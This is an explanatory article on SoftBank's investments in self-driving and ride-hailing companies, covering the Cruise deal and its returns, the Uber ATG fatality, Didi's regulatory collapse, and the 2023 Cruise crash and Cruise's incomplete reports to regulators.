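# SoftBank's investments in self-driving cars: Cruise, Uber, Didi, Nuro and Wayve

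## SoftBank's funds and why they invested in self-driving cars

Starting in 2018, SoftBank Group, an investment company in Tokyo, and the two Vision Funds it manages put billions of dollars into companies that were building self-driving cars or expected to run them. The largest sums went to Uber and Didi, the leading ride-hailing companies in the United States and China. Smaller sums went to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that tested its cars in San Francisco; Nuro, a Californian company that began with delivery vehicles; and Wayve, a London company that trains driving software. SoftBank had sold its stake in Cruise before the company's service collapsed after a crash in 2023. It still holds its investments in Nuro and Wayve at the end of 2026. SoftBank invested most of this money because it expected robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers while software does the driving, to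 make rides much cheaper. It also expected the owners of ride-hailing networks to decide which robotaxis got the passengers.

### SoftBank and its two funds

Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank in 1981 as a distributor of packaged software and is still its chairman and chief executive. He took the company into broadband, then mobile phones, then investing, with very uneven results. According to The Star's *SoftBank's chief pitches a new path for self-driving cars* (2024), the $20 million he put into the Chinese internet company Alibaba in 2000 earned SoftBank tens of billions, while its investment in the office-leasing company WeWork lost more than $14 billion. SoftBank also owns most of Arm, the British chip designer. In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) says he aims to make SoftBank the leading platform for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence.

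Vision Fund 1 started in May 2017 with about $100 billion, which made it the largest technology fund in the world. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund committed $45 billion, and Mubadala, a state investor from Abu Dhabi, committed $15 billion. SoftBank itself committed $28.1 billion, according to its *2019 Annual Report* (2019). Outsiders supplied about two thirds of the money, but a wholly owned SoftBank subsidiary, SB Investment Advisers, managed it. Son and Rajeev Misra, the subsidiary's chief executive, sat on the committee that considered each investment.

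In return, the outsiders had some protection. Of the total, $40 billion was preferred equity, which earned a fixed 7% a year ($2.8 billion on the full amount) however the investments performed, and its holders got their capital back first. Investors in the other $58.6 billion, which included all of SoftBank's money, received whatever remained. Son told analysts in May 2019 that SoftBank therefore owned about 48% of the part that collected the profits, though it had supplied only 28% of the fund (*Q4 2018 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2019). He presented this as good news. The structure did increase SoftBank's share of the profits in a good year, but it also meant that SoftBank would bear losses before the preferred holders did.

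At that briefing Son also announced plans for Vision Fund 2. He wanted it to be about as large as its predecessor, with SoftBank starting alone and other investors joining later. SoftBank set a target of $108 billion, but the outside commitments never came, and it financed the fund itself, with $30 billion by May 2021. SoftBank subsidiaries manage both funds, but in the second SoftBank had no Gulf investors to share losses with or answer to. Self-driving is also a modest part of Vision Fund 2's investments. By May 2025 the fund had put $9.7 billion into OpenAI alone, as SoftBank (2025) reported, more than four times what SoftBank pledged to Cruise in its 2018 deal.

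### How a robotaxi service works

Social Capital, an investment firm, divides self-driving into sensing, perception, localization, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect data. Software then picks out objects, such as a cyclist or a traffic cone, and works out where the car is, usually by comparing the sensor data with a detailed map. It predicts what the objects will do, chooses a path, and controls the steering and brakes to follow it. This cycle repeats many times a second. Robotaxis work only in certain areas partly because somebody has to map the streets first and keep the map up to date.

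During testing, a safety driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. A car is driverless only when it operates with no safety driver in the vehicle. If a driverless car is stuck or its software can't determine how to proceed, it can contact remote assistance staff, who look through its cameras from an office and advise it. For example, if a delivery van is blocking the lane, they might confirm that the car may go around it, while the software still does the steering.

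Assisted driving is a different product from a driverless car, although it can use much of the same technology. The software steers and brakes, but a human driver stays responsible and has to keep watching. The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Assisted driving is Level 2, and a driverless car that works within a defined zone is Level 4. The distinction matters to investors because a carmaker can sell assisted driving to anybody who buys a car, but it doesn't save a taxi company any wages. A robotaxi with a safety driver doesn't save wages either, and it also carries expensive sensors.

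Two state agencies issue permits for self-driving cars in California, where Cruise and Nuro did much of their testing. The Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) decides whether a self-driving car may use public roads, and issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment, its term for regular public use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the car may carry passengers, and also distinguishes between cars with and without safety drivers. Under the CPUC's rules when Cruise was operating, a company could charge fares only after moving from a pilot permit to a deployment permit. A company therefore needs permits from both agencies to sell driverless rides, and the DMV can stop the service by suspending its own permit. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets vehicle safety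 standards, investigates defects and can force a recall, but does not issue either kind of permit.

### The reasoning

In August 2018 Son told analysts that artificial intelligence (AI) would redefine every industry, and that ride-hailing was one of SoftBank's most important segments. His example, according to Alpha Spread's *Earnings Call Transcript*, was a map of a Chinese city on which Didi's software forecast the supply of cars fifteen minutes ahead. A district marked minus 12 would be twelve cars short. Drivers who went there early would find passengers sooner and earn more per trip, and passengers would barely wait. By May 2019 he had summed this up as "AI equals prediction" and was calling Uber an AI company rather than a taxi company. If he was right, the ride-hailing networks already had the forecasting and dispatch software that a robotaxi fleet would need. The networks were also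 growing fast. SoftBank (2018) put the combined annual value of rides and other orders at Uber, Didi, Grab (the leader in Southeast Asia) and Ola (its counterpart in India) at $90 billion, seven times what it had been three years earlier.

When Son spoke about replacing human drivers, he talked mostly about safety. SoftBank's slides of October 2018 gave the World Health Organization's figure of 1.25 million road deaths a year, followed by the slogan "No More Death in Traffic Accident". The cost estimates came from GM and financial analysts. According to GM's figures in Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019), ride-hailing cost about $3 a mile, most of it for the driver; without a driver, the cost would fall to around $1.

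BusinessLive's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son bets on ride-hailing industry, despite scepticism* (2019) reports a projection by Chris Lane, an analyst at the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein, that full automation could quadruple the industry's revenues and halve its costs. SoftBank's stakes in the four networks could then be worth between $240 billion and $430 billion by 2030, or 13 to 24 times the $18 billion it had paid for them. For this to happen, Lane said, a robotaxi would have to cost about $50,000 and be in use more than 60% of the time, or roughly 40 trips a day. Operating expenses would also have to fall to about 30% of revenue, from 77% at Uber and 88% at its American rival Lyft.

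The assumption about how much the cars would be used looks like the weak point. Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, whose estimate Axios compared with GM's, calculated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car, in part because it would spend less of its day with passengers than carmakers assumed. Drivers also clean, charge and look after their cars, so a robotaxi company needs someone else to do that work. In Semafor's *Uber's $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world* (2026), Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, still described servicing, insuring and repositioning robotaxis as a large business in its own right. A saving of $2 a mile is therefore closer to an upper bound than a forecast, and the actual saving depends heavily on how much of the day the cars carry passengers.

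SoftBank's investments in ride-hailing networks were supposed to help robotaxi companies find passengers. A new robotaxi company has cars but no customers, while Uber and Didi already had millions of customers who used their apps to get rides. If those apps sent passengers to a robotaxi fleet, it could be busy from the start instead of having to build up its own demand. Son said that SoftBank and Vision Fund 1 controlled 90% of the world's ride-hailing market through their investments.

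SoftBank had limited control over Uber and Didi. It owned 16.3% of Uber in May 2019, and Son had said the year before that its general policy was to hold 20% to 30% of leading companies and let them run themselves. Minority stakes are easier to sell, and founders accept them more readily, but they do not let an investor tell Uber whose cars to use. *Japan's SoftBank to sink $2.25B into GM autonomous car unit* (Krisher, 2018) reported that when SoftBank agreed to invest in Cruise, Michael Ronen, the managing partner who spoke for the deal, said SoftBank had no plans to integrate its transport companies and that each would decide for itself what was in its interest. Cruise was also planning its own ride-hailing service. SoftBank could introduce the companies to each other, but Uber and Didi would still decide whose cars carried their passengers.

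### Why SoftBank backed competitors

The same theory explains why SoftBank was willing to invest in companies that competed with one another. Son told a conference in Tokyo in March 2019 that he was backing the industry as a whole and "not investing into one horse", as BusinessLive reported. At a briefing in February, he had shown two photographs of Fifth Avenue in New York, one full of horse-drawn carriages in 1900 and the other full of Ford Model Ts in 1913. An investor who foresaw that change would not have needed to know which carmaker would win if they could buy stakes in several. Marinova (2018), in *Term Sheet*, called SoftBank's approach a bet on an entire ecosystem.

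Misra told a conference in June 2018 that Uber's board could have raised the money elsewhere, and had picked SoftBank because it owned stakes in Uber's rivals around the world. One of his examples, in Business Insider, was the merger of Uber's Southeast Asian business with Grab, three months after SoftBank's investment in Uber closed. Ride-hailing companies were spending heavily to take customers from each other, and a shareholder in both sides had good reason to want that to stop. Misra also said that Uber could not have entered Japan without SoftBank's help with the taxi unions, but SoftBank was setting up a taxi venture there with Didi at the same time.

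The approach made some sense for ride-hailing, since Uber, Didi, Grab and Ola each had a home region to dominate. But in self-driving, Cruise, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) and a unit inside Didi were all trying to build much the same thing. Owning several of them protected SoftBank against picking the wrong engineers, but not against the whole technology arriving late. SoftBank's managers expected it soon. GM was promising rides without a backup driver in 2019. Misra predicted a little more cautiously, at the 2019 Milken Institute Global Conference, that major Western cities would have thousands of autonomous vehicles by 2022 or 2023, Business Insider reported.

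By 2024 Son had changed the plan. The Star reported that he invited the heads of Honda and Nissan, among others, to the top of a Tokyo skyscraper and proposed that rival carmakers pool their driving data. They would use it to train one powerful AI system that could drive potentially anywhere, without the detailed maps that confined most driverless cars to certain areas. His theory now centred on a scarcity of data rather than of passengers. The executives worried about the cost, the time and antitrust law, and people close to Son warned that many of his ideas come to nothing. When asked how carmakers that shared their data could still compete, he said they would do it with speed. The pitch helps explain why SoftBank had just invested in Wayve, whose software is meant to work in many manufacturers' cars.

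### Who paid

The table lists the main investments. The amounts are what SoftBank paid or pledged, except where the table gives only the size of a whole funding round.

| Company | Date | Amount | SoftBank entity that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didi | Several rounds, to 2019 | More than $10bn in total | SoftBank Group subsidiaries; Vision Fund 1 held a stake by March 2019 |
| Uber | January 2018 | $7.7bn | A SoftBank Group subsidiary; Vision Fund 1 held the stake by March 2019 |
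| Cruise | Agreed May 2018 | $2.25bn pledged: $900m at closing, $1.35bn on a condition | Announced for Vision Fund 1; a SoftBank Group subsidiary held it at first |
| Nuro | February 2019 | $940m | Vision Fund 1 |
| Uber ATG | April 2019 | $333m of a $1bn round | Vision Fund 1 |
| Didi's self-driving unit | May 2020 | Led a round of more than $500m | Vision Fund 2 |
| Wayve | May 2024 | Led a $1.05bn round | SoftBank Group |
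| Wayve | 2026 | Co-led a round | Vision Fund 2 |

The last column is more complicated than most press reports of the time suggest. Krisher and the Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Softbank investing $2.25 billion in GM's driverless car business* both described Vision Fund 1 as the investor in Cruise, but SoftBank stated in October 2018 that a subsidiary held the stake outside the fund. Subsidiaries also held the Uber and Didi stakes outside the fund. *Why SoftBank Plans To Move Its $20 Billion Ride-Hailing Stakes* (Marinova, 2018) had reported in April that SoftBank planned to transfer its ride-hailing holdings, and by 31 March 2019 SoftBank listed Cruise, Uber, Didi and Nuro among Vision Fund 1's investments. The fund's Saudi and Abu Dhabi investors then shared in the gains or losses on these stakes. Ride-hailing had become the fund's largest segment, according to Fortune (2019).

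SoftBank Group led Wayve's 2024 round directly, not through either Vision Fund, and Nvidia and Microsoft also took part. Morrison Foerster, the law firm that represented the lead investor, names SoftBank Group Corp. as its client. Vision Fund 2 co-led the 2026 round. Because SoftBank also finances that fund, SoftBank's shareholders carry the risk of both investments, without the Gulf partners who shared the risk of the earlier ones.

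## What SoftBank paid for Cruise, Uber and Didi, and what it got back

SoftBank paid $900 million for its original stake in Cruise and sold it to GM for $2.1 billion in 2022, more than doubling its money. Many accounts of the deal say SoftBank invested $2.25 billion, which would imply a small loss, but that figure includes a second tranche that SoftBank never paid.

### The terms of the Cruise deal

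According to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018), a stock-exchange filing of 31 May, SoftBank agreed to pay $0.9 billion at closing for preferred shares equal to 10.9% of Cruise. It would pay another $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment", raising its stake to 19.6%. GM also invested $1.1 billion.

GM advertised a valuation of $11.5 billion for Cruise, which is SoftBank's $2.25 billion investment divided by the 19.6% stake it would buy. That figure averages the share prices of two tranches. If Cruise issued no other shares in between, each tranche would buy roughly the same number of shares, so SoftBank had agreed to pay about 50% more per share in the second. In return, it could wait to see whether the cars worked before paying for the second tranche. Honda agreed to invest in October 2018, and by February 2019 GM expected SoftBank to end up with 18.6%, according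 to National Law Review's *CFIUS Filing Clearance* (2019).

The preferred shares earned a dividend of 7% a year, which Cruise could pay in cash or "in kind", by adding it to what SoftBank could later claim. If someone bought Cruise or wound it up, SoftBank's liquidation preference entitled it to collect before GM and the ordinary shareholders. It would get the larger of its original price plus accrued dividends or what its shares would fetch if converted into ordinary ones. SoftBank could therefore share in Cruise's gains while having some protection against losses, limited by whatever money was left. The preference did not apply to a stock-market listing.

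SoftBank could not sell its Cruise stake to an outsider without GM's consent for seven years, until mid-2025. Before then, it could get out only through a listing, a sale of Cruise or an agreement with GM. After that, if Cruise had not listed, been spun off or been sold, SoftBank could exchange its whole stake for GM shares at a value set by independent appraisers, though GM could choose to pay cash instead. From the same date, GM could make SoftBank sell at no less than the original price plus accrued dividends.

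GM appointed five directors. SoftBank could nominate a sixth, but only with approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. CFIUS cleared the deal in July 2019. According to *US clears SoftBank's $2.25bn investment in GM-backed Cruise* (Arab News, 2019, from Reuters), it had worried that Cruise's technology might reach Didi, and it gave its approval after new assurances that SoftBank would have no access to the technology. CFIUS never approved the two seats SoftBank wanted on Uber's board, and SoftBank lost its claim to them when Uber listed in May 2019. These decisions made it harder for SoftBank to run its transport companies as a group, since it could not share engineering between Cruise and Didi even though it could own part of both.

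### Delay, dispute and buyout

General Motors expected the new money to take Cruise to commercial service at scale "beginning in 2019" (*SoftBank Vision Fund to Invest $2.25 Billion in GM Cruise*, 2018). In July 2019 Dan Ammann, who had left GM's presidency to run Cruise, said Cruise would miss that target and gave no new date. Cruise began testing without safety drivers in San Francisco in late 2020 and opened free driverless rides to the public in February 2022, more than two years late.

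Press reports disagreed on whether those rides triggered the second tranche. Hetzner (2022), in *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO*, wrote that Cruise had met the condition in February. Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank's $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise*, a Bloomberg story from the following month, said Cruise had yet to deploy its cars in a ride-sharing business. Cruise could not charge for driverless rides until June, which may explain the difference. Hetzner is probably right, because the contract required the cars to be ready for deployment, not to earn fares, and Cruise itself announced in February that the launch had triggered the payment.

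By then GM had settled a dispute with Ammann over control of Cruise by dismissing him in December 2021. Hetzner reported that Ammann was believed to want a stock-market listing and had resisted requests from GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, for help with assisted driving in GM's own cars. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder, replaced Ammann and said Cruise had plenty of cash and did not need the distraction of a listing.

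That meant SoftBank could not sell its stake through a public listing. On 17 March 2022 it sold the entire stake to GM for $2.1 billion, as General Motors (2022) disclosed the next day. GM also took over the $1.35 billion that SoftBank had committed but not yet paid, and afterward owned about 80% of Cruise. Employees had been counting on a listing too, so GM promised to buy shares from them regularly, at an expected cost of $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

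GM had a tax reason to want the stake. An American parent can generally include a subsidiary in its own tax return once it owns 80%, and GM reported a $482 million tax benefit from bringing Cruise back into its return (*GM letter to shareholders for the fourth quarter of 2022*, 2023). SoftBank lost ¥1.7 trillion in the twelve months to March 2022, mostly because technology shares fell (*Consolidated Financial Report*, 2022). Neither company said that these were its motives, but they make the timing easier to understand.

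The return is easy to work out if $0.9 billion was the whole cost. SoftBank received 2.3 times its money after about 3.75 years, or roughly 25% a year. Had Cruise added every quarterly dividend to SoftBank's claim, the floor under the liquidation preference would have grown to:

$$0.9 \times 1.0175^{15} \approx 1.17 \text{ billion dollars}$$

So GM paid about $0.93 billion more than the floor. Its accounts show a similar split. General Motors' *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data* divides a payment of $2,121 million into $1,212 million for the book value of the shares and a further $909 million, which the shareholder letter describes as a deemed dividend related to SoftBank's preferred shares. GM paid the higher price because it thought Cruise was worth it. SoftBank had no right to demand even the floor in 2022, since nobody was selling or closing Cruise.

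Arab News reported that SoftBank also took part in Cruise's $1.15 billion funding round in 2019, but SoftBank did not disclose its share. If it contributed $100 million, the multiple falls to 2.1. The unpaid tranche obliged SoftBank to invest more, but it also let SoftBank buy shares at a price agreed in 2018. Investors had valued Cruise at $30 billion in January 2021, so part of the $2.1 billion may have been compensation for giving up that right.

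Even so, SoftBank did well, in large part because it sold its stake in Cruise nineteen months before the crash that led regulators to stop the company's driverless service.

### Uber

SoftBank put more than eight times as much into Uber, but most of that money did not go to the company. In January 2018 it led a group of investors who bought shares at $33 each, mainly from Uber's early backers and employees. Uber received about $1.25 billion in new money. SoftBank paid an average of $34.50 a share for its own $7.7 billion stake. Reuters' figure of $9 billion is closer to the group's total.

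SoftBank began selling its Uber shares in January 2021, when it sold 38 million for about $2 billion, or roughly $53 each. It sold more that July, as its losses on Didi mounted, and sold the rest between April and July 2022 at an average of $41.47. That price was 20% above what it had paid more than four years earlier, a return of about 4% a year. SoftBank announced the exit in August 2022, when it badly needed cash and reported a record quarterly loss of ¥3.16 trillion.

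Uber had its own self-driving business, which it set up in Pittsburgh in 2015 and which became Uber ATG. In 2018 Uber spent $457 million on ATG and related technology, when its revenue was $11.3 billion.

On the night of 18 March 2018, two months after SoftBank's investment closed, one of ATG's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. ATG had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. When the software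 recognised the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it waited another second before braking, a delay ATG had added to prevent false alarms. ATG had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also blamed ATG for assessing risk poorly and supervising its drivers badly. ATG had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The software also failed, and ATG's decisions had made both it and the human backup less reliable.

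Vision Fund 1 invested its $333 million in ATG thirteen months after the crash and seven months before the board reported. Toyota and its parts supplier Denso invested the other $667 million in the round, which valued ATG at $7.25 billion. In December 2020 Uber transferred ATG to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. ATG's outside investors received Aurora shares. Press reports put ATG's value in the deal at about $4 billion, just over half what it had been twenty months earlier.

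In December 2022, five months after SoftBank sold its last Uber shares, Uber was offering rides in self-driving cars, as Son had expected ride-hailing companies to do. Customers in Las Vegas could ride in cars from Motional, a developer backed by Hyundai. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, joined Uber's app in Phoenix in 2023 and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and the Chinese company WeRide joined in Abu Dhabi in 2024. Uber later signed agreements with Nuro and Wayve. In August 2024, it also agreed to carry passengers in Cruise's cars, the kind of partnership SoftBank had hoped for in 2018, but GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis four months later, before the service had begun.

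### Didi

Didi was the largest of the three investments and the worst. SoftBank had spent about $11.8 billion on a stake that was 20.1% when Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. At the offer price of $14 a share, the stake was worth more than $13 billion. Two days after the listing, China's internet regulator opened a data-security review and barred Didi from signing up new users, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022 and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion that July. The ban on new users lasted until January 2023.

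SoftBank's Vision Fund business lost ¥825.1 billion ($7.3 billion) between July and September 2021, a record at the time, according to The Star's *SoftBank Vision Fund posts a record loss on Coupang plunge* (2021). Didi and Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, both contributed to the loss. The Vibes' *SoftBank posts first quarterly loss in 18 months* (2021) reported a net loss of ¥397.9 billion for SoftBank as a whole.

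Didi's shares have not recovered. SoftBank's *Investor Briefing* (2026) valued its Didi holding at $3.2 billion on 30 June 2026, against a total cost that the company now puts at $12.1 billion. SoftBank has sold almost none of the holding. Its paper loss is $8.9 billion, or 74%, which is more than seven times what it made on Cruise.

Didi has kept its self-driving unit, unlike Uber. Vision Fund 2 led the unit's first outside funding round in May 2020. In 2023 Didi planned to have mass-produced driverless cars on its network by 2025. The R2, a new model it developed with the carmaker GAC Aion, arrived in January 2026, according to DoNews' *滴滴自动驾驶*, a Chinese news timeline. The timeline also lists a further 2 billion yuan of funding in October 2025.

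Didi is now testing its R2 robotaxi without a safety driver, but only in designated zones of Beijing and Guangzhou, according to Vimal's *Didi launches driverless R2 robotaxi trials in China* (2026). Monika's *DiDi begins driverless passenger-carrying trials with Robotaxi R2 in Beijing, Guangzhou* (2026) confirmed that the cars were carrying passengers. On 4 December Didi announced that Mutua, a European insurance group, would invest in its self-driving unit and support its European plans, according to 凤凰网's *滴滴自动驾驶宣布将获得MUTUA战略投资，推进自动驾驶服务在欧洲落地* (2026). Didi had also planned to start pilots in the United Arab Emirates in 2026.

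### Were the ride-hailing stakes a bet on self-driving?

Judging by where the money went, SoftBank's investments in Uber and Didi were only to a small extent investments in self-driving cars. SoftBank spent about $19.5 billion on its stakes in the two companies. It invested less than a twentieth of that amount directly in their self-driving units: $333 million in Uber's and part of a round of just over $500 million in Didi's.

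Self-driving also had little to do with how the stakes performed. A Chinese regulator caused Didi's collapse. SoftBank attributed the 18% fall in Didi's shares between April and June 2026 to competition in Latin America. In the following quarter Didi lost 789 million yuan, chiefly because of heavy spending on subsidies abroad, while its Chinese business handled 40.9 million rides a day, according to 凤凰网's *滴滴三季度营收增12.2%净利降89%，国际业务亏损扩大拖累利润* (2026). A robotaxi trial in parts of two cities hardly affects numbers of that size. Uber's shares passed $90 in 2025, more than double what SoftBank got for its last ones, but by then Uber was making good profits from deliveries and rides with human drivers.

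A defender of Son's reasoning could argue that the stakes were always long-term options, and that SoftBank sold Uber too early to benefit. Uber's agreements with Waymo and the others support this, but robotaxis can also hurt ride-hailing networks. When Waymo said in December 2024 that it would launch in Miami with its own app, Uber's shares fell by almost 10% in a day. An investor who was sure that driverless cars were coming could not have known from that alone whether to buy or sell Uber.

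The Cruise stake was a much clearer bet on the technology, because Cruise had no other business. SoftBank now seems to make the same distinction. Its 2026 briefing lists Nuro and Wayve among its five largest holdings in "Physical AI", a category for robots and autonomous machines. Didi is not on the list, although SoftBank's stake in it is easily large enough to qualify.

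## How Cruise failed on safety and was closed

On 2 October 2023, about nineteen months after SoftBank sold its stake in Cruise, one of Cruise's driverless cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. She survived with severe injuries. GM bore most of the cost, and it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis fourteen months after the crash.

### Earlier warnings

Cruise's cars had been causing trouble for more than a year. San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of incidents in which Cruise and Waymo cars blocked its engines or drove into emergency scenes. Cruise recalled its software in September 2022, after one of its cars turned left in front of an oncoming car and people in both were hurt. It recalled the software again in April 2023, after another Cruise car ran into the back of a bus. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), a copy of the federal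 recall record, lists 300 vehicles whose software could misjudge how buses and tractor-trailers would move.

The CPUC nevertheless approved a larger driverless service on 10 August 2023, in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked the streets. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The California DMV then asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

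### The crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

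The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

These measurements come from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise filed Exponent's analysis with the CPUC, along with the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of what Cruise had told regulators (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The system worked as Cruise had built it, but it misjudged what was happening.

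The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them pointed to a collision. However, it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other. Once the Nissan had hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before impact because it detected something in the lane, which slowed the car by only 0.5 mph.

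The dragging had a different cause. Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision according to what they had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic to reduce risk and disruption (Cruise, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023), and in others it would stay where it was.

If the software had registered a frontal collision with the woman, it would have made an emergency stop. But she was so low and close to the car that its lidar detected only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, registered a side impact and planned a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have fixed this by itself, because after a collision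 the software already treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person, and its response depended on where it placed her.

The car stopped after 20 feet because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout. Remote assistance staff connected within seconds, but the car had already started moving without their advice. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the staff saw.

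Exponent calculated that the car would have needed to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting her. She landed in its lane at that moment, and the software reacted about half a second later. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on afterwards.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was more critical in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He pointed out that the car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car also had 2.9 seconds between the Nissan's collision and its own. Exponent wrote that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds. Koopman's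 argument is stronger, because a car that braked when it detected someone being hit a few feet away would probably have stopped in time, or at least hit her much more slowly.

### What Cruise told the press and regulators

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's managers focused on correcting them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise met with regulators later that day, according to Quinn Emanuel.

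Cruise still showed reporters a video that ended at the point of impact, and kept telling them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after" hitting her. Its managers now knew this was misleading, but they discussed a correction and decided against it. One employee wrote that they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, after a San Francisco politician told its reporter about it.

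Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video of the whole event and answer whatever they asked. At the NHTSA meeting, the connection kept failing, and the engineer showing the video paused it at the impact and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the dragging, although a Cruise lawyer had called it the "biggest issue" while preparing for the meeting.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. About an hour later, it filed a written report that left out the dragging, even though NHTSA requires a description of what happens after a crash. A paralegal had drafted the report with little supervision from Cruise's lawyers. A second report, about a week later, repeated the omission. Cruise corrected the omission in early November, after pressure from GM.

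The DMV and Cruise disagree about what happened at their meeting. DMV officials said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees there recalled playing the full version over a poor connection, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of the engineer's computer did not settle the matter. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the officials that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, and Cruise did not upload the full video for the DMV until 13 October.

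Cruise briefed the CPUC by telephone and again left out the dragging. In a sworn statement published by the CPUC (2023), the agency's analyst said that Cruise's representative had not offered her any video. The representative said he had offered it, and internal messages from before the dispute support his account. Cruise gave the CPUC the video on 19 October, with a written account that mentioned the car pulling over but not the dragging.

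On the first day, only the city's police, fire and transport officials got a clear account of what happened. The video played for them without interruption, and when they asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, Cruise's staff said yes.

### Deception or poor judgement?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. In January 2024 it blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find enough evidence that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging with city officials, so hiding the same facts from the DMV would have made little sense.

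Some evidence also suggested that Cruise intended to deceive the regulators. Employees told the lawyers that colleagues had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging, and one recalled hearing that "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief after a meeting does not prove a plan to deceive before it. That is fair, but several employees had reason to suspect that the regulators had missed something important, and none of them called back to explain.

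Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing from GM's. The report is therefore much better evidence about Cruise's managers than about GM.

In November 2024, the Justice Department charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors hold off on pursuing the charge as long as Cruise meets certain conditions.

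The charge concerned the written report, while Quinn Emanuel had considered Cruise's dealings with regulators as a whole. Companies may also settle a charge without fully agreeing with it. But after accepting this one, Cruise could hardly claim that it had only shown poor judgement.

| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits, with immediate effect |
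| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine, with three years of conditions |

The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Under its agreement with NHTSA, Cruise also identified and amended four incomplete crash reports. The three payments add up to about $2.1 million, and Cruise was losing that much roughly every seven hours in 2023. Its settlement with the pedestrian was between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports.

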